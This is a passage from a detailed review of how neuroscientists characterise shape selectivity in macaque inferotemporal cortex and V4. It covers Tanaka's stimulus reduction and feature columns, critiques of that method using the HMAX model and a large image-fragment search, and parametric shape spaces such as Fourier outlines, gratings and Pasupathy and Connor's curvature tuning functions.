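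Tanaka's view of single cells changed little over the next two decades. In *Object Recognition in Inferotemporal Cortex*, Tanaka (2017) again attributes the selectivity of single IT cells to moderately complex features "defined by physical parameters". He looked for object categories instead in the response patterns that Kiani and colleagues had recorded across many cells.

### Columns

Tanaka's laboratory also used critical features to study how TE is arranged. In V1, cells stacked through the thickness of the cortex prefer lines at similar angles, and physiologists call such a stack a column. It wasn't clear whether TE could have columns too, because shapes differ in so many ways that their similarity is harder to define than the similarity of two angles. Fujita, Tanaka and colleagues (1992), in *Columns for visual features of objects in monkey inferotemporal cortex*, reported that TE does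 have columns.

They first used a single electrode to record two neighbouring cells, or one cell and a small cluster they couldn't separate, and determined the critical feature of the first cell. In most cases the second cell also responded to the first cell's best and second-best stimuli, though its preferences differed slightly.

To measure how far the similarity extended, they pushed an electrode a long way through the cortex and determined the critical feature of a cell near the middle of its path. They then tested cells at other points along the path using only that feature, rotated versions of it, and control images that had not driven the first cell. When the electrode went straight down, cells through nearly the whole thickness of the cortex responded to the critical feature or to something related. When it went in at a slant, the similarity extended an average of only 400 micrometres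 across the surface. Beyond that, cells either responded to nothing in the set or responded to the control images.

Tanaka divided the surface of this part of TE into squares of 500 by 500 micrometres and estimated that it held 1,300 modules. He used a width above 400 micrometres because a slanting electrode can pass through the edge of a column and make it look narrower than it is. The estimate depends heavily on this width. The total implies a surface of about 325 square millimetres, which would hold roughly 2,000 modules if each were 400 micrometres wide, or 900 if each were 600.

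The evidence for columns depended on stimulus reduction. Several studies that tested neighbouring TE cells with a fixed collection of object pictures found no similarity in what the cells preferred. Tanaka's laboratory attributed this to the pictures. If all the cells in a column respond to star-like shapes, but one prefers five points and its neighbour prefers eight, the two cells would respond to different pictures and seem unrelated, because five-pointed and eight-pointed shapes occur in different objects. Stimuli made by varying one cell's critical feature, in this case the star, would show that both cells respond to similar shapes.

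A stimulus set based on one cell's preference tends to make any single neighbour look similar, because it never tests what else that neighbour might respond to. But the experimenters used the same kind of set with the slanting electrodes, and there the similarity disappeared after a short distance, so the choice of stimuli can't by itself explain the difference between going down through the cortex and going across it.

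Wang and colleagues tested the clustering with a different technique, optical imaging. Active cortex takes oxygen from the blood, and deoxygenated blood absorbs more red light, so active regions look slightly darker to a camera. Almost any picture darkened most of TE. To find the regions that preferred a particular stimulus, they subtracted the average image across all the stimuli, which left dark spots about half a millimetre wide, close to the width of Fujita's columns. The spots were fairly repeatable. Maps from the first and second halves of the same session overlapped by 78 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for maps of different features. In one hemisphere, they compared the spots with 13 marked sites where they had earlier determined a cell's critical feature. At 11 of these sites, that feature produced a dark spot.

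The images also cast doubt on the idea of 1,300 separate modules. A single critical feature usually activated several spots, averaging about one per three square millimetres. If each spot is one module, each feature activates roughly one module in twelve, so the number of modules is a poor guide to how many different features TE represents. Spots for different features could also overlap. Tanaka describes three cells from a single electrode penetration whose critical features all contained a change in brightness. Each feature activated a spot about 500 micrometres wide, and the three spots extended in different directions from the electrode, together covering 1,100 micrometres. When the laboratory showed a face turning from one profile to the other, the active spot moved gradually across the cortex. Tanaka therefore revised the scheme so that columns overlap and together form larger units,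 within which some property of the feature changes continuously.

*Relationship between functional structures and horizontal connections in macaque inferior temporal cortex* (2025) describes optical imaging of TE with pictures of animals, fruits, plants, stuffed animals and gadgets instead of critical features. Different objects again activated small spots in different places. This supports the clustering, since nobody had fitted these pictures to a particular cell. It doesn't show that each spot extends down through the cortex as a column, because the camera records only the surface.

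The idea of a column as a basic unit has met a similar difficulty elsewhere in the brain, which *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* (2026) calls the problem of missing boundaries in considering whether scientists should retire the term "cortical column". In the touch area of the cortex, responses change abruptly about every 500 micrometres, but stained sections show no boundaries between the supposed columns. The case for columns in TE also rests on what the cells respond to, with only indirect support from anatomy. When Tanaka's laboratory injected a tracer into a single small site in TEO, it labelled nerve endings in just three to five patches of TE. These patches extended through all the cortical layers and were 200 to 380 micrometres wide, slightly narrower than the columns found with electrodes.

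## Does stimulus reduction reach what the neuron prefers?

In 2003, after more than a decade of using the method, Tanaka acknowledged its main weaknesses. He wrote that the first survey can't cover every kind of object, so it may miss some very effective features. Recording time and "the imagination of the experimenter" also limit the simplifications tried on each cell. He noted that people had sometimes questioned the method's objectivity for these reasons.

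He replied that the alternatives have limits too. Some laboratories used sets of shapes that can be combined mathematically to make any outline, but responses to these shapes predict responses to others only if the neuron adds up its inputs linearly, which he thought unlikely so far along the visual pathway. Pasupathy and Connor's curved outlines worked well in V4 but might be too simple for TE. In a fast stream of photographs, each picture can interfere with the response to the one before, though he expected this to be rare because most TE cells respond to few of the pictures. He suggested combining the last two methods to test TE cells on a large and systematic range of complex shapes. His reply is a good reason to use several methods, but it doesn't answer the objections to reduction.

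Tanaka also cautioned that his laboratory's flat drawings of critical features were only convenient descriptions. He argued that a neuron's selectivity can be defined only by listing the changes to the stimulus that experimenters have tried and how far each one reduced the response. A single drawing can't show, for example, that 51 per cent of TE cells kept firing at more than half their maximum while the laboratory varied the critical feature's height-to-width ratio over more than an eightfold range.

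### How the order of removal can change the answer

A hypothetical cell responds to a picture with three parts, A, B and C. It fires 20 spikes per second if A and B are both present, 20 if C is present without A, and 0 otherwise.

| Parts shown | Spikes per second |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 20 |
| A and B | 20 |
| B and C | 20 |
| A and C | 0 |
| C alone | 20 |
| A alone, or B alone | 0 |

An experimenter starts with the whole picture and deletes one part at a time, keeping a deletion only if the cell still fires at 20. If she deletes C first, the response holds. Deleting either A or B next would silence the cell, so she reports AB as the critical feature. A colleague who deletes A first also sees no change, then deletes B as well and reports C. Both followed the procedure correctly, yet their answers share no parts. Someone who tried deleting B first would see the response vanish and might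 conclude that B was essential, although C alone drives the cell just as well.

Now suppose the cell would fire at 40 for another part, D, which was not in the original picture. Deleting parts of ABC can never produce D. The experimenter has never seen the cell fire above 20, so she has no reason to think a better stimulus exists.

The order of removal doesn't matter if a cell requires one fixed group of parts and is unaffected by everything else, because every sequence then ends with that group. It can matter when any of several groups is enough on its own, or when one part cancels the effect of another. An experimenter could look for such cases by reducing a second effective object for the same cell and checking whether both reductions end at the same feature. Tanaka's procedure did not include this test, since it reduced only the most effective picture.

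This weakens the argument that, because different cells led from the same picture to different critical features, the cells must have determined the outcome. Two identical cells could also end up with different features if the experimenter deleted parts in a different order for each. The similarity between neighbouring cells in a column is better evidence, because the experimenters had worked out the critical feature using only one of them.

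If a picture has few parts, an experimenter can avoid the problem by showing every combination. In *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe*, Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone (2009) did this with a cartoon face made of hair, outline, eyes, irises, eyebrows, nose and mouth. With each of the seven parts present or absent, there are 2⁷ = 128 pictures, including a blank one. The researchers tested 33 neurons in the middle face patch, an area that brain imaging had shown to respond much more to faces than to other objects. Each cell's firing depended directly on one to four of the parts. In one cell, the outline, eyes and irises increased the firing and the hair reduced it.

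Each cell that Freiwald and colleagues recorded often fired at its maximum rate both for the whole face and for several partial faces, so a reduction could have stopped at any of several features. This makes it more plausible that Tanaka's laboratory missed a simplification for the four face cells whose stimuli it could not reduce. But Freiwald and colleagues recorded in a different place and used cartoons, so the two groups of cells may differ.

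Showing every combination of parts soon becomes impractical. A picture with n parts has 2ⁿ combinations, whereas deleting one part at a time takes at most n(n + 1)/2 tests. For seven parts, that is 128 tests against 28, and for 20 parts, more than a million against 210. Even a complete set contains only parts of the original picture, so it could not reveal a preference for D.

Deleting a part can also add something to the picture. *Symmetric Objects Become Special in Perception Because of Generic Computations in Neurons* (2017) warns that an isolated part has extra features along the edge where it used to join the whole, so a cell that stops firing may be reacting to the new edge and not to the missing part. Instead of showing isolated parts, the experimenters in that study built many whole objects from a few parts and estimated each part's contribution from the responses. The summed contributions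 predicted the actual responses with an average correlation of 0.68 across 180 IT neurons. Freiwald and colleagues chose cartoons partly because they could remove a cartoon nose without leaving a cut edge.

### Simpler pictures, new activity

If each column in TE signals one feature, a simplified picture should activate some of the columns that the original activated and no others. Tsunoda and colleagues tested this in 2001 by optical imaging, making 12 comparisons between the patches of cortex activated by an object and those activated by a simplified version of it.

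| Effect of simplifying the picture | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Some patches disappeared and none appeared | 5 |
| Some patches appeared and none disappeared | 2 |
| Some patches disappeared and others appeared | 5 |

New patches appeared in seven of the 12 pairs, including the fire extinguisher and its body alone. Tsunoda and colleagues kept the idea of feature columns but added that certain other features can silence a column even when its own feature is present. On this account, the brain represents an object by a combination of active and inactive columns, and removing part of the object can reactivate a silenced column.

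Single neurons can behave similarly. *Integration of head and body orientations in the macaque superior temporal sulcus* (2025) describes neurons tested with pictures of a monkey's head, its headless body, and the whole monkey, with the head and body in the same positions as when shown alone. The response to the whole monkey was typically smaller than the sum of the responses to the head and the body. Some neurons responded to the head or the body alone but not to the whole monkey.

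If the survey contained only whole animals, none of them would make such a cell fire, so the experimenter would record it as unresponsive and never begin a reduction.

### A face unit that seemed to prefer a handle

Knoblich and Riesenhuber (2002), in *Stimulus Simplification and Object Representation*, proposed a different explanation for the new patches. They obtained pictures of four objects and 12 simplified versions from Tsunoda's experiment and showed them to HMAX, a computer model of the ventral pathway. Half of the simplified versions came from the fire extinguisher.

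HMAX alternates two kinds of layer. In one, each unit compares its part of the image with a stored pattern and responds more strongly the better they match. In the other, each unit takes the largest response from a group of units that respond to the same pattern at different positions or sizes, so its response changes little when the pattern moves or changes size. After two rounds of these layers, the model has 256 units that correspond roughly to V4 neurons. Knoblich and Riesenhuber connected these to 200 units at the top of the model and set the connections so that each top unit responded most strongly to a different face, rather than to a fire extinguisher or any simple shape.

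Every unit's response lay between 0 and 1, and nearly any picture produced some response, so Knoblich and Riesenhuber had to choose a threshold for counting a unit as active. They tried every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and sorted the 12 pairs by whether active units appeared, disappeared or did both. At thresholds of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the tally for the face units was identical to the one for the monkeys' cortex, with units only disappearing in five pairs, only appearing in two and doing both in five. The results were similar at all thresholds from 0.1 to 0.7.

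Knoblich and Riesenhuber then looked at how individual face units responded as the picture of the extinguisher became simpler. Tsunoda's group had recorded an IT neuron that, judging from its responses to the simplified pictures, "seemed to require sharp protrusions for activation". One of the model's face units behaved similarly. It responded weakly to the whole extinguisher, more strongly as the picture became simpler, and most strongly among these pictures to the handle. An experimenter using reduction would have reported that the unit preferred a handle, or sharp protrusions in general. But the unit's response to its preferred face was 1.0, about twice its response to the handle, and the face had no obvious sharp protrusions.

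The rising response would have encouraged the experimenter at every step. Knoblich and Riesenhuber argue that simplification follows a single path through an enormous space of shapes, and that increased firing along the path doesn't guarantee that it leads to the preferred stimulus. The path can reach a "dead end", where no simplification the experimenter tries improves the response, even though a very different image would double it. The handle is such a dead end, because simplifying it would never produce a face.

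### How far the simulation applies to real cells

The simulation is a valid counterexample because Knoblich and Riesenhuber had set the unit's preferred stimulus, and reduction would have led to something else. The procedure alone therefore doesn't establish that a critical feature is close to what the neuron prefers. But one chosen unit is not enough to estimate how often the procedure goes wrong in the brain, and Knoblich and Riesenhuber did not show that the recorded neuron was a face cell.

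The unit was also less selective than most real face cells seem to be. In the recordings by Freiwald and colleagues, objects other than faces evoked on average 17 per cent of the response to real faces, while the handle evoked about half of the model unit's maximum. The comparison is rough because the 17 per cent is an average over many objects and cells, whereas the handle was the best of several pictures for one unit. Making the model more selective would not necessarily remove the problem. Squaring every response would lower the handle's from about 0.5 to 0.25 and leave the face's at 1.0, but the pictures would keep the same order. The reduction would therefore still lead to the handle, although noise might hide the weaker responses along the way.

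This particular mistake would have been unlikely in Tanaka's laboratory, because the first survey usually included models of animals. A face would probably have driven the unit harder than the extinguisher did, so the experimenter would have started with the face. The laboratory did find face cells this way. The danger is greater for a neuron that prefers something nobody thought to put in the collection. The experimenter would then start with an object that drove the neuron only moderately, and reduce it to a neat but misleading critical feature.

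The matching tallies are weaker evidence than they appear. Knoblich and Riesenhuber compared how many pairs were of each type, not how each pair behaved, and they treated one model unit as equivalent to a patch of cortex containing a great many cells. The 256 units in the middle of the model, which were not tuned to faces, also produced new activity at a wide range of thresholds. Their proportions were wrong mainly because they were very sensitive to contrast, and the simplified extinguishers had higher contrast. Several kinds of unit can therefore be expected to produce new activity after simplification, so such activity can't establish which kind TE contains.

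Knoblich and Riesenhuber preferred a scheme in which the brain identifies an object by its similarity to various familiar objects, each with its own group of tuned cells. In the model, a unit's response falls whenever the pattern of its inputs moves away from the pattern for its preferred face. Adding a curved line to a picture could therefore reduce the response even if no connection specifically inhibited curved lines. They also objected that Tsunoda's scheme would have trouble with several objects in view, because one object's features could silence columns needed to recognise another. The data from the 12 pairs are compatible with either scheme.

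Their point about the word "simple" is a stronger objection to reduction. Each face unit took inputs from all 256 units below it, but it could have taken them from only the few that its preferred face activated most. It would still respond fully to that face, but also to many other things that activated those few inputs. With a single input, it would respond to just one feature. Whether such a unit is tuned to an object or to a feature is therefore a matter of degree. A shape that looks simple to a person may also activate more of the model's units than one that looks complicated. Experimenters stop reducing at the simplest sufficient image, but they judge simplicity by eye, and their ranking may be quite different from one based on how many of the neuron's inputs each image activates.

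### Replacing parts instead of removing them

An experimenter who only removes parts of a stimulus can also mistake the kind of property that matters to the neuron. Yamane, Tsunoda and colleagues (2006), in *Representation of the spatial relationship among object parts by neurons*, combined optical imaging with recordings from TE in anaesthetised monkeys. They found neurons that responded to objects with clearly separate parts and were more sensitive to the arrangement of those parts than to the details within each one. Quite arbitrary features could activate these neurons if they were in the right relative positions.

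If an experimenter removed either part from such an object, the arrangement and the response would both disappear. The experimenter would correctly conclude that the cell needed both parts, but might then define the critical feature by two particular shapes when many others would have worked. Replacing one part with a different shape in the same position tests whether the particular shape matters. When Tanaka did this for the pear cell, it did matter. TE thus seems to contain some cells that need particular shapes and others that need only the arrangement, and experimenters need tests beyond reduction to tell them apart.

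### Searching half a million image fragments

Owaki, Vidal-Naquet and colleagues (2018), in *Searching for visual features that explain response variance of face neurons*, replaced the experimenter's step-by-step choices with a computer search. The team included Manabu Tanifuji, who had also worked on the 2001 and 2006 studies. They objected that reduction describes features only qualitatively, so nobody can use a critical feature to calculate how a cell will respond to a new object.

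They first recorded how the face-preferring parts of anterior IT responded to a fixed set of images. At each of 51 sites in three hemispheres, they averaged the activity of many neurons at different depths, so the results describe small pieces of cortex rather than single cells. They then cut 560,000 small fragments, of 28 shapes and sizes, from 7,753 photographs that the monkeys had not seen. A program converted the fragments and the test images into maps of local colour and of local edges in four orientations, roughly imitating the early visual cortex.

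For each fragment, the program predicted a response to every test image. It slid the fragment across the image at several sizes, measured the mismatch d at each position, and kept the best match:

R = max exp[−(α d²(edges) + (1 − α) d²(colour))]

A perfect match gives R = 1, and a poor one gives a value near 0. The weight α, between 0 and 1, determines how much edges count relative to colour. Combining each fragment with 11 weights and 36 size ranges gave about 222 million candidates. For each recording site, the program selected the candidate whose predictions correlated best with the recorded responses.

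In the first two hemispheres, where the monkeys had seen 104 images, the best candidates reached an average correlation of 0.68. A search this large will find good matches by chance, so the team shuffled the responses from one site among the images. The best candidates still reached 0.47 on average, compared with 0.82 for the real responses. The real match was significantly better than the shuffled ones at 32 of the 35 sites. The third hemisphere allowed a better test because the team had responses to 1,000 images. The program chose fragments using 500 of them and predicted the responses to the other 500. The average correlation was 0.59 for the first half and 0.53 for the second, so the fragments accounted for a little over a quarter of the variation in responses to new images.

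At 32 of the 35 sites in the first two hemispheres, the best fragments came from pictures of things other than faces. One showed part of a pelican's beak in front of a fence. The fence's horizontal bars matched the dark bands formed by a monkey's eyes and mouth, and the beak and an upright bar supplied edges that helped to distinguish monkey faces from human ones. An experimenter simplifying a face by hand would have been unlikely to arrive at this fragment.

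Owaki and colleagues also tried simpler candidates (single striped patches) and more complex ones (whole faces). Both did worse than the photograph fragments at almost every site, even when the sets were roughly the same size. This agrees with Tanaka's view that IT cells respond to moderately complex features, and the result doesn't depend on the order in which anyone deleted parts. But the formula requires a whole-face template to match an image point by point, so it is a poor model of a cell that responds to whole faces despite differences between them. This may partly explain the low scores for whole faces.

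At 17 of the 35 sites, fragments from different photographs tied for the best score, so the search often failed to identify a unique feature. At one site, the predictions from two tied fragments had a correlation of only 0.72, so they would often differ for a new image. The site may have contained neurons with different preferences, or single neurons may have responded to more than one feature.

The program tested far more features than an experimenter could have tried during a recording, all against the same responses. But it was limited to features in the 7,753 photographs and to neurons that a single fragment could describe. In a preliminary analysis, the correlations were lower outside the face regions. The team never showed the monkeys the fragments it selected. These existed only as maps of edges and colours, and many different pictures could have produced the same map, so there was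 no single picture to show. In Tanaka's procedure, the experimenter saw the neuron fire for the critical feature. Owaki and colleagues could calculate a predicted response to any image, but they didn't know whether the feature behind the prediction would make the neurons fire at all.

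## What do families of measurable shapes reveal about a neuron?

An experimenter who builds stimuli from numbers has both a picture and a description of the feature, whereas Owaki and colleagues had no single picture of the feature behind their predictions. Such stimuli form a parametric shape space, a family of shapes each described by a few numbers, such as width, height and tilt for rectangles. The experimenter shows a sample that covers the whole family, including the many shapes that barely drive the cell, and then fits a function that converts the numbers into a firing rate.

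The fitted function estimates the cell's tuning function. It predicts responses to shapes in the family that the monkey never saw, so the experimenter can test those predictions.

Experimenters don't have time to show a cell every possible shape, so they have to choose a family of shapes in advance. Pasupathy recommends starting with a hypothesis about which properties matter and sampling only the part of shape space that tests it (*Neural basis of shape representation in the primate brain*, 2006).

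### Outlines built from waves

Charles Gross's group, which had found the hand cell, tried this on IT in the early 1980s. They used Fourier descriptors, which treat an outline as a circle with regularly spaced bulges. If every line drawn outwards from the centre crosses the outline only once, one way to write the idea is

r(θ) = r₀ [1 + A₂ cos(2θ + φ₂) + A₃ cos(3θ + φ₃) + …],

where r is the distance from the centre to the outline in direction θ. The term with 3θ adds three bulges, A₃ determines how far they stick out, and φ₃ turns them around the centre. With enough terms, the sum can approximate any such outline as closely as the experimenter likes.

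In 1983 Schwartz, Desimone, Albright and Gross reported that some IT cells responded to outlines within a particular range of frequencies, meaning numbers of bulges, even when the overall size changed considerably. If responses had also added up the way outlines do, a short list of measurements would have predicted the response to every outline. For example, a cell that fired at 10 spikes per second for a three-bulge outline and at 15 for a seven-bulge outline would have fired at 25 for an outline combining the two.

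Albright and Gross tested this in 1990 and found that it failed. According to Tanaka, a TE cell's response to a compound outline was far from the linear combination of its responses to the components. He concluded that IT does not use Fourier descriptors as building blocks for representing objects.

The 1990 result does not refute the selectivity found in 1983, but it changes the possible explanations for it. Adding bulges to an outline also makes each bulge narrower and more sharply curved, so a cell that responds only to a certain curvature would seem to prefer a certain number of bulges.

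Op de Beeck, Wagemans and Vogels (2001), in *Inferotemporal neurons represent low-dimensional configurations of parameterized shapes*, still used shapes of this kind to control how similar two stimuli were, though they accepted that the visual system does not code the waves directly. They recorded the responses of 124 TE neurons to 24 outlines, in three groups of eight. Within a group, the outlines differed only in the amplitudes of two of the waves. A neuron's response generally fell steadily as the outlines became less similar to the one it responded to most strongly in that group.

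That regularity did not carry over from one group to another. One cell responded quite differently to two similar outlines in the same group, yet about equally to two outlines from different groups that looked nothing alike. Across the population, responses put the shapes in nearly the same order as the two amplitudes did, but in one group, changing one amplitude consistently affected the responses more than changing the other by the same amount. The monkeys' judgements of similarity also depended more on that amplitude.

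### Rings, spokes and crosses

In V4, the first large alternative to bars came from gratings, patterns whose brightness rises and falls smoothly. The usual grating in vision research has parallel stripes and is called Cartesian. Its brightness at any point is

L = A₀ + A₁ cos(2πfu + θ),

where u is the distance across the stripes, f sets how closely they are spaced and θ shifts them sideways. Replacing u with some other quantity bends the stripes. Kouh and Riesenhuber (2003), in *Investigating Shape Representation in Area V4 with HMAX*, list the stimuli that Jack Gallant's group used.

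| Class | What replaces u | What the pattern looks like | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartesian | Nothing | Parallel stripes | 30 |
| Polar | Distance from the centre, angle around it, or both | Rings, spokes or spirals | 40 |
| Hyperbolic | √(uv), with v measured at right angles to u | Stripes that bend around a cross | 20 |

Gallant, Braun and Van Essen (1993) tested 118 V4 cells in *Selectivity for polar, hyperbolic, and Cartesian gratings in macaque visual cortex*. Sixteen per cent responded significantly more to polar or hyperbolic gratings than to Cartesian ones, 8 per cent had the opposite preference, and about three quarters had no significant preference. Among the cells selective for polar or hyperbolic gratings, those preferring rings were the most common.

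The longer study by Gallant and colleagues (1996), *Neural Responses to Polar, Hyperbolic, and Cartesian Gratings in Area V4*, is more informative because it fitted a tuning curve, in this case a bell-shaped Gaussian, to each cell's responses to each class of grating. Among 103 cells from anaesthetised monkeys, the fit succeeded for at least one class in 98 cells and for at least two in 87. The peaks were scattered throughout the three classes. Only 18 cells had a best response to one class that differed significantly from their best responses to both others. When the researchers grouped cells by their whole pattern of responses, the most distinct group was highly selective for hyperbolic gratings, most cells fell into two groups that favoured polar gratings, and no group favoured Cartesian ones.

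Most of those 87 cells had smooth tuning curves in two or three different families, and they can't all have been encoding ring spacing and stripe spacing as such. A smooth tuning curve therefore doesn't show that the experimenter has found the property a cell encodes. Gallant and colleagues concluded that V4 cells are "neither simple feature detectors nor simple filters" for any one of the three families.

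Kouh and Riesenhuber's simulation supports the same conclusion. They tested HMAX, the computer model in which Knoblich and Riesenhuber had simulated stimulus reduction, on the gratings. Each of the model's middle units combined four neighbouring inputs tuned to the orientation of edges. Nobody had designed these units to respond to rings or crosses, yet they showed a bias towards polar and hyperbolic gratings. Kouh and Riesenhuber concluded that gratings are too simple a set to reveal which shapes these areas encode.

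### From single corners to closed shapes

Anitha Pasupathy and Charles Connor began with a more specific guess, that the brain describes an object partly by the corners and curves along its outline. Theories of vision and experiments on human perception both suggested this. In a 1999 study, they recorded the responses of 152 V4 neurons to 156 stimuli, mostly single angles and curves pointing in eight directions. According to Pasupathy, roughly a third of the neurons had strong, systematic tuning for these features. One neuron fired most for sharp convex angles pointing left or up and to the left. Straight edges oriented like the sides of those angles were among its least effective stimuli, so tuning for edges could not explain the result.

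The 2001 study used 366 shapes to test whether this kind of tuning survived when the corner was part of a closed outline instead of alone on the screen. Apart from two plain discs, each shape had two, three or four convex projections, at least 90 degrees apart. Each projection ended in a sharp point or a medium curve, and arcs bending inwards or outwards joined neighbouring projections. Pasupathy and Connor drew every combination these rules allowed, each in up to eight orientations.

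All 109 neurons in the main test responded to a wide variety of shapes. Only two neurons gave all their responses above half the maximum to shapes with the same number of projections. One cell responded strongly to crescents, triangles, teardrops and four-pronged shapes that all had a convex projection near the bottom left.

To turn this observation into a function, Pasupathy and Connor divided each outline into four to eight pieces of roughly constant curvature. Curvature is the rate at which the direction of the outline turns as one moves along it. For a circle it is 1 divided by the radius, and at a perfectly sharp corner it is infinite. Since no fitting program can handle an infinite value, they compressed the scale:

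c′ = 2 / (1 + e^(−ac)) − 1, with a = 0.125.

Here c is the curvature in radians per receptive-field radius. A straight edge has c′ = 0, a sharp convex corner has c′ = 1, and a sharp concave corner would have c′ = −1. The formula compresses high curvatures, so raw values of 8, 16 and 32 become 0.46, 0.76 and 0.96. This is reasonable because a tight enough curve looks like a corner.

The second number for each piece was its angular position around the shape's centre, with 0° at the right and 90° at the top. Two further numbers, the direction a piece pointed and its distance from the centre, added little in this set. Most pieces pointed straight outwards, so their direction was nearly the same as their angular position.

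The predicted response to a whole shape is then

r = max over pieces p of [k × ∏ᵢ exp(−(Xᵢₚ − μᵢ)² / 2σᵢ²)].

Xᵢₚ is the value of property i (curvature or position) for piece p. The cell's preferred value of that property is μᵢ, and σᵢ measures how much deviation the cell tolerates. Each piece gets a score between 0 and k, which is highest if the piece has exactly the preferred curvature and position. Only the highest-scoring piece determines the prediction. A program chose the k, μ and σ that minimized the squared errors over all 366 shapes.

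### One prediction by hand

For the bottom-left cell, the best fit had a preferred position of 229.6° with σ = 26.7°, and a preferred curvature of 1.0 with σ = 0.42. One of the cell's effective shapes had three sharp points joined by three concave arcs. The table gives each piece's score as a fraction of k, with each arc placed midway between its neighbouring points.

| Piece | Position | Curvature c′ | Score |
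|---|---|---|---|
| Point at bottom left | 225° | 1.0 | 0.985 |
| Point at top left | 135° | 1.0 | 0.002 |
| Point at right | 0° | 1.0 | Below 0.001 |
| Arc at left | 180° | −0.3 | 0.001 |
| Arc at bottom | 292.5° | −0.1 | 0.002 |
| Arc at top right | 67.5° | −0.1 | Below 0.001 |

For the first row, the point lies 4.6° from the preferred position, so the position factor is exp(−4.6² / (2 × 26.7²)) = 0.985. Its curvature equals the preferred curvature, so the curvature factor is 1. The maximum of the column is 0.985, so the function predicts almost the strongest response the cell can give.

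Changing the shape shows which features affect the prediction. Replacing the point at bottom left with a medium curve (c′ = 0.75) lowers the prediction to 0.83 of k, and replacing it with a broad convex curve (c′ = 0.2) lowers it to 0.16. Turning the original shape 45 degrees anticlockwise moves its points to 45°, 180° and 270°, and the highest prediction for any of them is only 0.32. Making the point at the right sharper or blunter doesn't change the prediction.

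Among the shapes with a point at bottom left, those whose outline bent inwards at the bottom, next to the point, drove the cell strongly, while those that bulged outwards there evoked much weaker responses. The two-number function gives both kinds the same score. Pasupathy and Connor therefore also described each piece by the curvatures of its two neighbours. This cell's preferred curvature for the anticlockwise neighbour was −0.15, with σ = 0.21. An arc of −0.1 there multiplies the score by 0.97, and a broad bulge of 0.2 multiplies it by 0.25. The correlation between predicted and actual responses rose from 0.70 to 0.82. The clockwise neighbour hardly mattered.

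### How well the curvature function fitted

The example cells were among the best. Pasupathy and Connor compared the curvature functions across all 109 cells with several functions based on straight edges or on the shape's overall tilt, as if each shape were a bar.

| Function fitted to each cell | Median correlation with actual responses |
|---|---|
| Curvature and position | 0.46 |
| The same, with neighbouring curvatures | 0.57 |
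| Two such functions added together | 0.64 |
| Orientation of edges | 0.21 |
| Orientation of edges, and which side is bright | 0.29 |
| Tilt and elongation of the whole shape | 0.24 |
| Tilt, length and width of the whole shape | 0.29 |

The simplest curvature function has five adjustable numbers and the last function in the table has seven, so the advantage doesn't come from having more numbers to adjust. A correlation of 0.57 accounts for about a third of the variance in a cell's responses. Pasupathy and Connor estimated that noise made up 41.6 per cent of the variance, so no function of the shape could have explained more than 58.4 per cent. Of this explainable variance, the version with neighbouring curvatures explained about 55 per cent and the version with two functions about 70 per cent.

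Kouh and Riesenhuber object to this approach. They argue that infinitely many functions pass through any limited set of data points, so studies that choose a function after seeing the responses are "doomed to fail" unless they start with a theory of how the brain builds the feature. Pasupathy and Connor did start with a hypothesis about contours, and they also ran a check that partly answers the objection. They fitted the function that included neighbouring curvatures to a random two thirds of the shapes and used it to predict responses to the remaining third. The median correlation was 0.61 for the shapes used in fitting and 0.48 for the others. A function that was merely overfitted to the first set would have done far worse on the second. But the new shapes were made from the same kinds of pieces as the old ones, so the check provides little evidence about responses to photographs, textures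 or solid objects.

The comparison with edges was also uneven, because the sample left out many cells tuned only to the orientation of a bar, and the shapes contained none of the long straight edges that such cells respond to most strongly. Pasupathy and Connor expected many V4 cells in an unbiased sample to be strongly tuned for orientation. Other families of stimuli have led to other accounts of V4. For example, David, Hayden and Gallant (2006) proposed in *Spectral Receptive Field Properties Explain Shape Selectivity in Area V4* that cells are tuned to the mixture of orientations and spatial frequencies in an image.

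A further test makes the claim about position more convincing. A cell might appear to prefer a point at the top right of a shape only because one spot in its receptive field is more sensitive than the rest. To check this, the experimenters moved an effective shape and an ineffective one around the receptive fields of 33 cells. Responses changed with location, as expected, but in every case the strongest response was to the shape with the preferred piece of outline.

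In the other test, they used teardrops whose point they could tilt and slide sideways separately. If only the direction of the point mattered, the best sideways offset should have stayed the same at every tilt. In 23 of 29 cells, the best offset instead moved opposite to the tilt, so that the tip stayed in roughly the same place relative to the centre of the shape. These cells depended on where the point was, not just on which way it faced.

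In 2002, Pasupathy and Connor asked whether the cells together carried enough information to recover a whole outline. They used each cell's tuning function and its response to a shape to estimate which curvatures appeared at which positions. Pasupathy reports that the combined estimate accurately represented complete shapes as collections of boundary pieces. The information is therefore available in V4, though later areas may not extract it in the same way.

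### Several pieces at once in posterior IT

Brincat and Connor (2004), in *Underlying principles of visual shape selectivity*, applied the approach to the next stage of the pathway, TEO and the posterior part of TE. They again measured responses to large sets of silhouettes with known curvatures and positions. Neurons there combined information about several pieces of the outline, so the function describing a neuron's responses had to specify which pieces affected them and how those effects combined.

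In simplified form, for two pieces, the function is

r = b + w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + w₁₂G₁G₂.

G₁ and G₂ are Gaussian scores like those used for V4, from 0 (no such piece in the shape) to 1 (a perfect match), and b is a baseline. The weights w₁ and w₂ describe linear combination, in which each piece adds the same amount whether or not the other is present. The last term is nonlinear because it contributes only when both pieces are present.

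Two hypothetical cells with a baseline of zero both fire at 30 spikes per second for a shape containing both pieces. In the first, w₁ and w₂ are each 15 and w₁₂ is 0, so either piece alone evokes 15 spikes per second. In the second, w₁ and w₂ are each 0 and w₁₂ is 30, so neither piece alone evokes a response. Tanaka's pear cell behaved like the second, since neither the body nor the head drove it separately. The two cells have the same best shape and would give the same critical feature, but only the second signals that the two pieces occur together.

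Brincat and Connor found both kinds of combination in posterior IT. The resulting response patterns were spread over many different shapes, and they concluded that examples of effective stimuli could not adequately describe them. They described the patterns with a tuning function instead, which accurately predicted responses to the varied silhouettes in their set. Simple addition had also failed for Albright and Gross's compound outlines, but a shape space with localised pieces and a term for their interaction lets experimenters measure how far responses depart from simple addition.

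### A space of cartoon faces

For cells that respond mostly to faces, an experimenter can choose a much narrower family of shapes. Recording from the middle face patch, Freiwald and colleagues varied 19 parameters of their cartoon face's geometry, such as the width of the face, the distance between the eyes, the size of the irises and the slant of the eyebrows. Each parameter could take 11 values, from −5 to +5.

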